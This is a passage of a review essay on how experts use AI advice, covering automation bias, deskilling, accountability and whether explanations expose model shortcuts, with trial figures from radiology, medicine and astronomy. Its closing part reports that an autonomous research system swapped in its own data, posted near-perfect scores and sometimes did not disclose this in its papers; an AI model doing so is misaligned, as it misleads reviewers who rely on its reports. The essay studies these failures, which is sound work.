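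Large trials show that using a model's advice can be justified. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the screen and in 40.4% without it.

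*Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value on a later judgement. It is one way advice can mislead, but it doesn't depend on trust in machines, since the starting value can also come from a colleague or the expert's own first guess. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general weakness in how people take advice.

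Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, may be an example. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of them could consult the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

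Doing worse than a model does not by itself show that an expert is averse to its advice. The US hurricane forecasters in the first section did slightly worse than Google DeepMind's model at some ranges in 2025, but nobody could be sure during the season which model would turn out best.

Automation bias is also hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have given the same wrong answer without advice. To estimate how many errors the advice caused, a study must also record how well people do unaided on the same cases.

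### Radiologists with right and wrong advice

The most cited experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what doctors do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, gives the size of each group:

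| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups did almost equally well, so checking only those mammograms would have shown little effect of experience. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

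The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones but never had radiologists work without suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The study shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible, but not how often they would be misled at work.

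A smaller study found that the most experienced readers resisted the AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to show that experience gives reliable protection, and the mammography results suggest that it does not.

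Both experiments mainly concern commission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read alone, but only 39% when they saw the AI's prompts for other findings. This is better evidence of harm than the mammogram ratings because it includes a comparison with unaided reading, although the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

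### Physicians and language models

A language model's advice can be as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such advice on physicians in a randomised trial, which Sánchez reviews. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received model suggestions with errors planted in three of the six written cases, while the other received unmodified suggestions. The physicians could choose when to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course had not fully protected them. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it cannot show whether the course reduced the problem.

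In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from real medical notes whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. In two of each participant's four cases, a program highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The trainees were right in 69% of decisions when the program was right and in 0% when it was wrong, though small samples like this one can produce striking figures.

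The trainees' 0% accuracy with wrong advice comes from four decisions. If their true accuracy were 50%, they would still get all four wrong about 6% of the time. The participants who had completed their training were right in 4 of 6 decisions when the program was wrong, but in only 9 of 16 when it was right. Without the program, they had been right in 15 of 22. They may have been ignoring good advice, or the difference may be due to chance.

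In one case the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child had autism, but the program suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who worked without the program. Participants were somewhat more confident with the program's help, and about equally confident whether its suggestion was right or wrong.

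### How accurate the advice must be

Whether advice helps an expert overall depends on how often it is right, how much right advice helps and how much wrong advice harms. Suppose the biochemist predicts correctly whether a design will clump 80% of the time on her own. With correct advice she is right 92% of the time, and with wrong advice 45%. If the advice is right with probability p, her accuracy is

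0.92p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.47p

She breaks even when this equals 0.80:

p = (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.92 − 0.45) ≈ 74.5%

Wrong advice lowers her performance by 35 percentage points and right advice raises it by 12, so she needs about three pieces of right advice to offset each wrong one.

| Accuracy of the advice | Biochemist with the advice | Better of biochemist and model, each alone |
|---|---|---|
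| 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 74.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% |

With advice that is 90% accurate, the biochemist improves by seven points but does worse than the model would alone. She and the model together do better than either alone only if the advice is between 74.5% and about 85% accurate. Above that range, a laboratory that cares only about accuracy would do better to leave the decision to the model, provided the model stays as accurate as it was in testing.

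*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 real experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while people who used AI to create something, such as a text, did relatively better. An average over such different tasks poorly predicts results in any one laboratory, but it gives little support to the common assumption that adding an expert makes a good model safer.

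The break-even calculation assumes that the biochemist, working alone, is equally accurate on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the model fails mostly on hard designs that she would also misjudge, its wrong advice causes fewer additional errors. Wrong advice can cause more additional errors if the model fails on designs she finds easy, although she may also be more likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

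She also needs to know how accurate the model is on the designs she is reviewing, because this can be far below its average accuracy. In the laboratory's original example, only ten of the 100 top-scored designs bind. If she takes a high score to mean that a design will bind, she will be wrong about the other 90, even if the model is 90% accurate on held-out proteins. She can still use the score to decide which designs to examine.

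### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Experts can often say they are unsure instead of accepting or rejecting a claim. The biochemist, for example, can mark a design as uncertain and send it for a cheap solubility test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether advice makes people stop doing this. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, which the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

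In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6%. One of the later experiments allows a full breakdown:

| No money at stake | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available | 2% | 11% | 87% |

Right answers also fell by more than half, so the wrong answers did not come only from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. Some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

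Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that from the experiment, and someone who has found such tools reliable elsewhere could reasonably expect a correct answer about a film. The results show more clearly how much harm misplaced trust can do than that the trust was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

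The participants were not experts, and film trivia is very different from research, but the result is still relevant to work in which "undetermined" is a legitimate finding. A biologist who sorts cells into types, for example, may leave the ambiguous ones unlabelled. If she instead accepts a model's label for every cell, the data will no longer show which cells were ambiguous, and people who analyse the data later will treat the guesses as observations.

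### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to make experts record their own judgement before they see the model's. This requires them to examine the case themselves and prevents the model's advice from anchoring their first opinion.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this order with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, or 57%. The participants gave a first opinion, saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis:

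| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Participants lost 4.8 points when the advice was wrong and gained 13.4 when it was right. At those rates, the gains would offset the losses even if the advice were right only about a quarter of the time. One reason the gains were larger is that the participants did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so the AI's strengths partly made up for their weaknesses. Students lost 9.6 points when the advice was wrong, more than twice as much as qualified radiographers.

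These figures are too favourable to use as a general estimate. On their own, the participants did only slightly better than chance, and many viewed the X-rays on a phone. They also looked at each examination several times, and no group looked again without AI, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents rate mammograms alone, then again four weeks later with AI output and their own earlier ratings in view. The residents changed 9.7% of their ratings. Of the breasts that experts rated suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second. Seeing their earlier ratings may have anchored them, which would protect them against bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice.

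Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared different timings of AI advice. Online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the advice appeared either with the faces or only when participants asked for it. When they had to ask, they did so in about 27% of trials, presumably when unsure, and followed the advice more often than advice that appeared automatically. By not asking in the other trials, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed right advice. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

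In another experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs first and saw the AI's opinion only if it disagreed with theirs. The errors, as a share of all decisions, were as follows:

| | Advice shown with the faces | Judge first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Both arrangements were better than no advice, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Judging first helped people resist wrong advice that they saw, and they gave in to it in 0.9% of all decisions. But in another 1.9%, they had initially made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. A laboratory that reviews only the cases where its expert and its model disagree will also miss the mistakes they share.

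Delaying the advice can also reduce accuracy when the advice is good. Suppose that judging first reduces the biochemist's loss from wrong advice from 35 points to 20, but also reduces her gain from right advice from 12 points to 8, because she clings to her first opinion. With advice that is 70% accurate, she will be right 79.6% of the time if she judges first and 77.9% if she sees the advice at once. With advice that is 90% accurate, she will be right 85.2% of the time if she judges first and 87.3% if she sees it at once. Under these assumptions, the delay improves her accuracy only if the advice is less than about 79% accurate. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, participants who judged first were less willing to follow right advice when they saw it, but they still made fewer errors on the pairs that the AI got right. Such reluctance therefore need not lower accuracy, but a laboratory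 can't assume that delaying the advice will do no harm.

### Incentives, accountability and training

Financial stakes make people only somewhat more careful. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. They could decline to answer at no cost. When a reminder of the payments accompanied every question, participants with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined 8% instead of 2%. Those without AI declined 41%. Participants with AI would have lost about 6 cents a question on average, compared with half a cent for those without it.

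The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, participants who saw it declined 7% of the questions, while those who did not see it declined 39%. This matters because search engines and writing programs now often show AI answers that users did not request.

An older remedy is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer commission errors. In RSNA's release, Dratsch also suggests accountability, along with teaching users how the system reaches its results and showing the probability of each output, but his experiment did not test these measures. Warnings alone may do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong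 advice on chest X-rays even though they had been told that the system was unreliable. Developers also try to prevent over-reliance by attaching explanations to the advice, but the explanations may be inaccurate, or people may not use them well.

### Loss of skill

An expert who relies on a model for a long time may become worse at working without it. This *deskilling* differs from automation bias because it appears when the advice is absent, and it can happen even if the advice was always right.

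The main evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible adenomas, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

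Van Zyl calls this study the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can make doctors perform worse without it. Sánchez is more cautious, because the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. Other trends, the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. For example, if doctors started to use the software mainly on patients at higher risk, they would find fewer adenomas in the remaining patients even if their skill had not changed. The researchers adjusted for several factors and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

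Sánchez found no other direct study, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people must work without the tool. The software raised detection by 14 points in the trial described earlier, so a doctor who always has it could lose 6 points of unaided skill and still find more adenomas than before. A laboratory that depends on a commercial model is more vulnerable, because the company can withdraw the model. Van Zyl also worries that trainees who use such systems from the start will never acquire the skill. Studying experienced doctors can't show whether this happens.

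### What carries over to scientists

None of these trials tested scientists making decisions in their own research, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation. The same problem arises even for professions close to those tested. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has tested how sonographers, who make ultrasound images, respond to deliberately wrong advice, and that its warnings to them rest on studies of mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology slides.

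Van Zyl reports that reviews find more automation bias under time pressure. Scientists usually have more time than a radiologist with a stack of images, which suggests that they should be less prone to it. But extra time helps only if they use it to check the advice, and some advice is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in mammography and colonoscopy partly because it points to a spot that the doctor can inspect at once, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis. If it is right, a bare score for a protein is poor advice in this respect, because it gives the biochemist nothing to inspect and only a bench test can check it.

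Feedback is also slower in research. A hurricane forecaster learns within days whether a model was right, but a chemist may wait months for a synthesis. If the laboratory rejects a candidate on the model's advice, nobody learns whether the model was right. Researchers may therefore trust a poor model, or ignore a good one, for longer.

A laboratory can measure how much its experts rely on the model by testing them on designs with known bench results. The biochemist would judge a random half of the designs with the model's score and the other half without it, which gives all three figures in the break-even formula. Her accuracy when the advice is wrong is the hardest to measure. If the model is 90% accurate, it will be wrong on only about ten of every 100 designs she judges with scores, and an accuracy of 45% on those ten would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way.

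Planting extra errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, would give a more precise answer, and with 40 wrong scores the margin falls to about 15 points. But she may notice that the scores are less reliable and start to discount them. In the radiography study, where the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, average trust fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A test with many planted errors could make her look more sceptical than she normally is, when the model is nearly always right.

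## Whether an explanation is needed, and whether explanations work

A bare score gives the laboratory's biochemist nothing to inspect, so an obvious remedy is to demand an explanation of how the model reached it. The argument for this demand has four steps:

1. Relying on an output is justified only if someone can foresee its failures or catch them.
2. Accuracy in a test does not secure this outside the tested conditions.
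3. An explanation does.
4. Unexplained outputs should therefore not drive decisions.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how scientists can lose some control over a method when nobody can explain its outputs. They control a method to the extent that they can establish that it meets their field's standards and trace how it produces its results. Biologists can do both for PCR, the routine technique for copying DNA, because they can check each step and say how it led to the outcome. Scientists often can't do this for a neural network, since the features it relies on may not match any human concept, which makes shortcuts hard to anticipate. But Ratti rejects the view that machine learning has taken science out of human control, because scientists still control other important parts of the work.

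The second step has good support. One example is the X-ray models that learned to recognise hospitals. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) recounts another from cosmology. A network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Because the network is opaque, nobody can easily say what it had learned.

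But the conclusion would follow from the first three steps only if an explanation of the model were the only way to foresee or catch failures. There are at least two others, a record of the work and an independent check. An *explanation of the model* describes which input features affect the output, and how. A *record of the work* lists what a person or program did to get a result, such as which data they used and how many versions they tried. An *independent check* tests the result itself, as a bench test does, regardless of how it was produced.

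### Trust without understanding

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. He concluded that a medical model's accuracy should be carefully validated for a specific task, but that an explanation should not be required.

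The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, while a held-out test measures how well a model's outputs match stored labels. In the radiotherapy example, the model's accuracy rose while more patients died. London's argument therefore supports using an unexplained model that has passed a trial, but not one that has only passed a held-out test.

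The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a general version of this position, *computational reliabilism*, in 2018. According to Doboszewski and Elder, it holds that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time, even when nobody understands how it works.

It is hard to decide which cases to count when judging a model's reliability. The protein laboratory's model, for example, is reliable on held-out proteins, but most of its top-scored designs do not bind. A reliabilist needs a track record on cases like the ones at hand, and according to the second step, a test may not provide one. A reliabilist can therefore accept the second step but reject the assumption that only an explanation can make up for the missing track record.

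Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity does no harm when scientists use outputs only to decide what to investigate, because the later investigation supplies the evidence. The laboratory uses its ranking this way. If a design scores well for a bad reason, the bench test will show that it does not bind, and the laboratory will have wasted one test. His argument is weaker for good designs that score poorly, because no investigation follows unless the laboratory also tests some rejected designs.

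### Asteroids and black holes

Astronomers have used an opaque model to search the Hubble telescope's archive for the trails that passing asteroids leave on images. In the project that Doboszewski and Elder describe, 11,482 volunteers marked trails by eye, and a neural network was trained on their labels. The network flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. They could reject the rest without knowing why the network had picked them, because an expert can look at an image and judge whether it shows a trail. This check does not show how many trails the network missed.

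Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such a method:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers track the biases that their choices introduce.
- They first test the method where other methods have already given results.
- In unexplored territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The Event Horizon Telescope is a harder case. It links radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes, but the dishes sample so little of the signal that many different images fit the data. Software fills the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. The astronomers run several programs with different assumptions and trust the features that persist across programs, such as the ring of light. They treat bright spots on the ring, whose positions differ between programs, as artefacts.

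This analysis is slow. The team published an image from its 2018 observations only in 2024, so neural networks are attractive because they are faster. One of them, α-DPI, proposes values for features such as the ring's diameter, and a second calculation measures how well each proposal fits the telescope data. That calculation can rule out a bad proposal from an opaque network, but it cannot identify the right one when many images fit the data.

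PRIMO, another machine-learning method, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. It fills the gaps using patterns from 30,720 simulated images. Its algorithm is comparatively transparent, and Doboszewski and Elder trace the problem to the simulations. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation reproduces all eleven measured properties. Astronomers cannot tell whether a physical assumption, a numerical approximation or one of the measurements is at fault. If the real object looks unlike every simulation, PRIMO could fill in the wrong details, and the older images are too coarse to reveal the mistake. The worry is smaller for M87, because some simulations pass all the tests there and PRIMO still works when trained on images of random structures.

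An independent check can reveal an error without identifying its cause. For Sagittarius A*, the eleven measurements establish that the simulations are wrong somewhere, but astronomers need an explanation to learn which assumption causes the failure and repair the simulations.

### A proof that nobody can follow

Mathematics offers the clearest case against requiring explanations. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language in which every step applies a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. No mathematician could understand an AI-written proof with two million steps, but if the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms. Mathematicians can read the kernel's code and run the proof through a second checker written by someone else.

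The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If the statement mistakenly includes a condition that no number satisfies, it is trivially true and its proof is useless. Someone therefore has to read and understand the statement, though not the proof. A mathematician may also want to know *why* the theorem is true, which the kernel's check does not explain.

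Similarly, a bench test in the protein laboratory can justify a claim about a design without explaining it. But a bench test covers only one design, whereas the kernel checks a theorem for every case at once. To trust the next 1,000 scores, a laboratory has to generalise from the designs it has tested, which again leaves doubt about untested conditions.

### Models that people can read

Rudin accepts that people need to see how a model works, but she doubts that anyone can explain a black box after the fact. Such post hoc explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The simpler model shows one way the black box might work, but it must be wrong about some cases, because otherwise it would be the same model.

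Selection makes this worse. Suppose a short rule reproduces the model's pass-or-fail predictions for 95% of a laboratory's 10,000 designs. The 500 it gets wrong could include all of the top 100, which are the designs the laboratory is about to make. The rule would then describe the model well on average but be useless for those 100 designs.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. She argues that, with enough work, it can usually match a black box. Recent figures support her for one type of data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used 25 facts about each stroke patient to train four kinds of model to predict whether the patient would die within six months. The AUC was 0.794 for both a logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine, which shows the effect of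 each input as a curve. It was 0.792 for a large combination of decision trees and 0.789 for a neural network.

That result concerns a table of 25 columns. No short list of rules predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold does, and some particle physicists expect that better performance from neural networks in their field will mean less readability. Doboszewski and Elder point out that a readable model also takes more expert labour to build.

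People also need enough subject knowledge to judge what a readable model has learned. Doctors could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. If a readable model in the protein laboratory had a rule that a certain surface loop helps binding, perhaps nobody would know enough to object.

### Whether explanations expose a shortcut

The third step of the argument holds only if an explanation exposes the fault and its reader recognises it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both conditions by planting shortcuts in image models. They trained the models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. A model counted as flawed if adding the planted feature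 to a new image switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. *Heat maps* colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. *Concept scores* measure how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". *Influence rankings* list the training images that most affected the output.

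When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps highlighted the tag, but they often highlighted it for sound models too. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, flawed models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the type of heat map, and sound models scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model relied on it. No type of heat map reliably revealed the blurred background. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but a user has to name the right concept first.

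A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also examine only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of such images give no useful warning, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four types, the heat maps of flawed and sound models resembled each other only weakly, at 0.32 to 0.42, so the shortcut may have left some trace. However, someone judging a single model has no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations differ between flawed and sound models, and concludes that some kinds of explanation may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

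Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
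|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat warier of the flawed model, but a rating of 3 is still only the middle of the scale. The only people who rejected the model were those who had both a warning and concept scores.

Explanations can also disagree. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes three networks that graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each more than 82% accurate. LIME, a common explanation method, highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The highlighted regions alone don't show whether the networks rely on different features, as underspecified models may, or whether LIME misdescribed at least one of them.

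### Whether explanations help the people who read them

Even a correct explanation doesn't help if its reader overlooks the fault it reveals. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. They saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased model, these clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

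A review of the field, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a second experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with a prediction, then with a heat map as well. The accuracy in the two experiments was:

| | No AI | AI prediction | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
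| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps recovered only about 2.3 points. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may have restored more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. The neurosurgeons' extra gain of 0.8 points was also not statistically significant. The review rated only 8 of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence is weak both for and against explanations helping.

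Explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that when people judged the tone of reviews or answered logic questions with an AI's help, explanations made them more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

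More trust is useful where people ignore good advice. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cases than the dispatchers, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers without them. The alerts came without reasons, and some researchers think reasons would have made dispatchers act on them. Nobody has tested this, and dispatchers may instead have disregarded alerts because the software also raised many false alarms. If Bansal and colleagues' result also holds for dispatchers, reasons would make them act on the false alarms too.

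A laboratory can test whether its experts use the content of explanations or are merely reassured by them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. Doctors chose insulin doses with a model's advice, and in ten cases the researchers scrambled the explanations so that the stated reasons no longer matched the case. If experts decide equally well and feel equally sure with scrambled and real explanations, they are not using the content of the real ones.

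### An audit through predictions alone

A language model can examine another model at much greater length than a person can. Liu and Yang tested whether this finds real faults. For each of the four kinds of stroke model, they trained one model for each of two outcomes, then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One copy underestimated risk in a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. The subgroup flaws and some of the steps lowered a 50% risk to 27%, while the other steps raised a 27% risk to 50%.

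The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times, in 96 *black-box* runs. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see the model's internals and did not know which models had a planted flaw. A typical run took 16 minutes. In another six *white-box* runs, it could also read the internal numbers of the two unflawed neural networks.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always had the same outcome, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

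Its lists also contained much else. Of 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 655 (60%) failed a test that they had fixed in advance:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang sorted the failures into the last three groups only after seeing the results. Most of the failed reports were trivial rather than invented. But 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model. A user therefore can't conclude from a list of problems that a model is seriously flawed. Each report needs to be checked against the model's predictions, which a program can do without new patients.

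Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had to supply these itself. But the model's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would find a kind that its instructions didn't mention.

The auditor also wrote a formula to describe each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for a formula that an analyst fitted. The auditor's formulas typically had 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. An explanation faithful enough to trust may be too long to understand, as one would expect from Rudin's argument. For the two networks, reading their internal numbers raised the share of variation accounted for only from 94.7%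 to 95.1%.

Explaining the models revealed little about strokes. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, such as two symptoms together raising the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs, so a researcher who treats a model's explanation as a discovery will usually be wrong. A conventional statistical search proposed 101 relationships, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that the original patients' data did not support, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%.

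### What a finished paper leaves out

Some faults are in the research around a model, so no explanation of the model would reveal them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up without human help. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it before.

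In one experiment, 20% or 30% of the test labels were flipped at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of its own, but had not looked at the test answers. Its papers sometimes did not mention the replacement.

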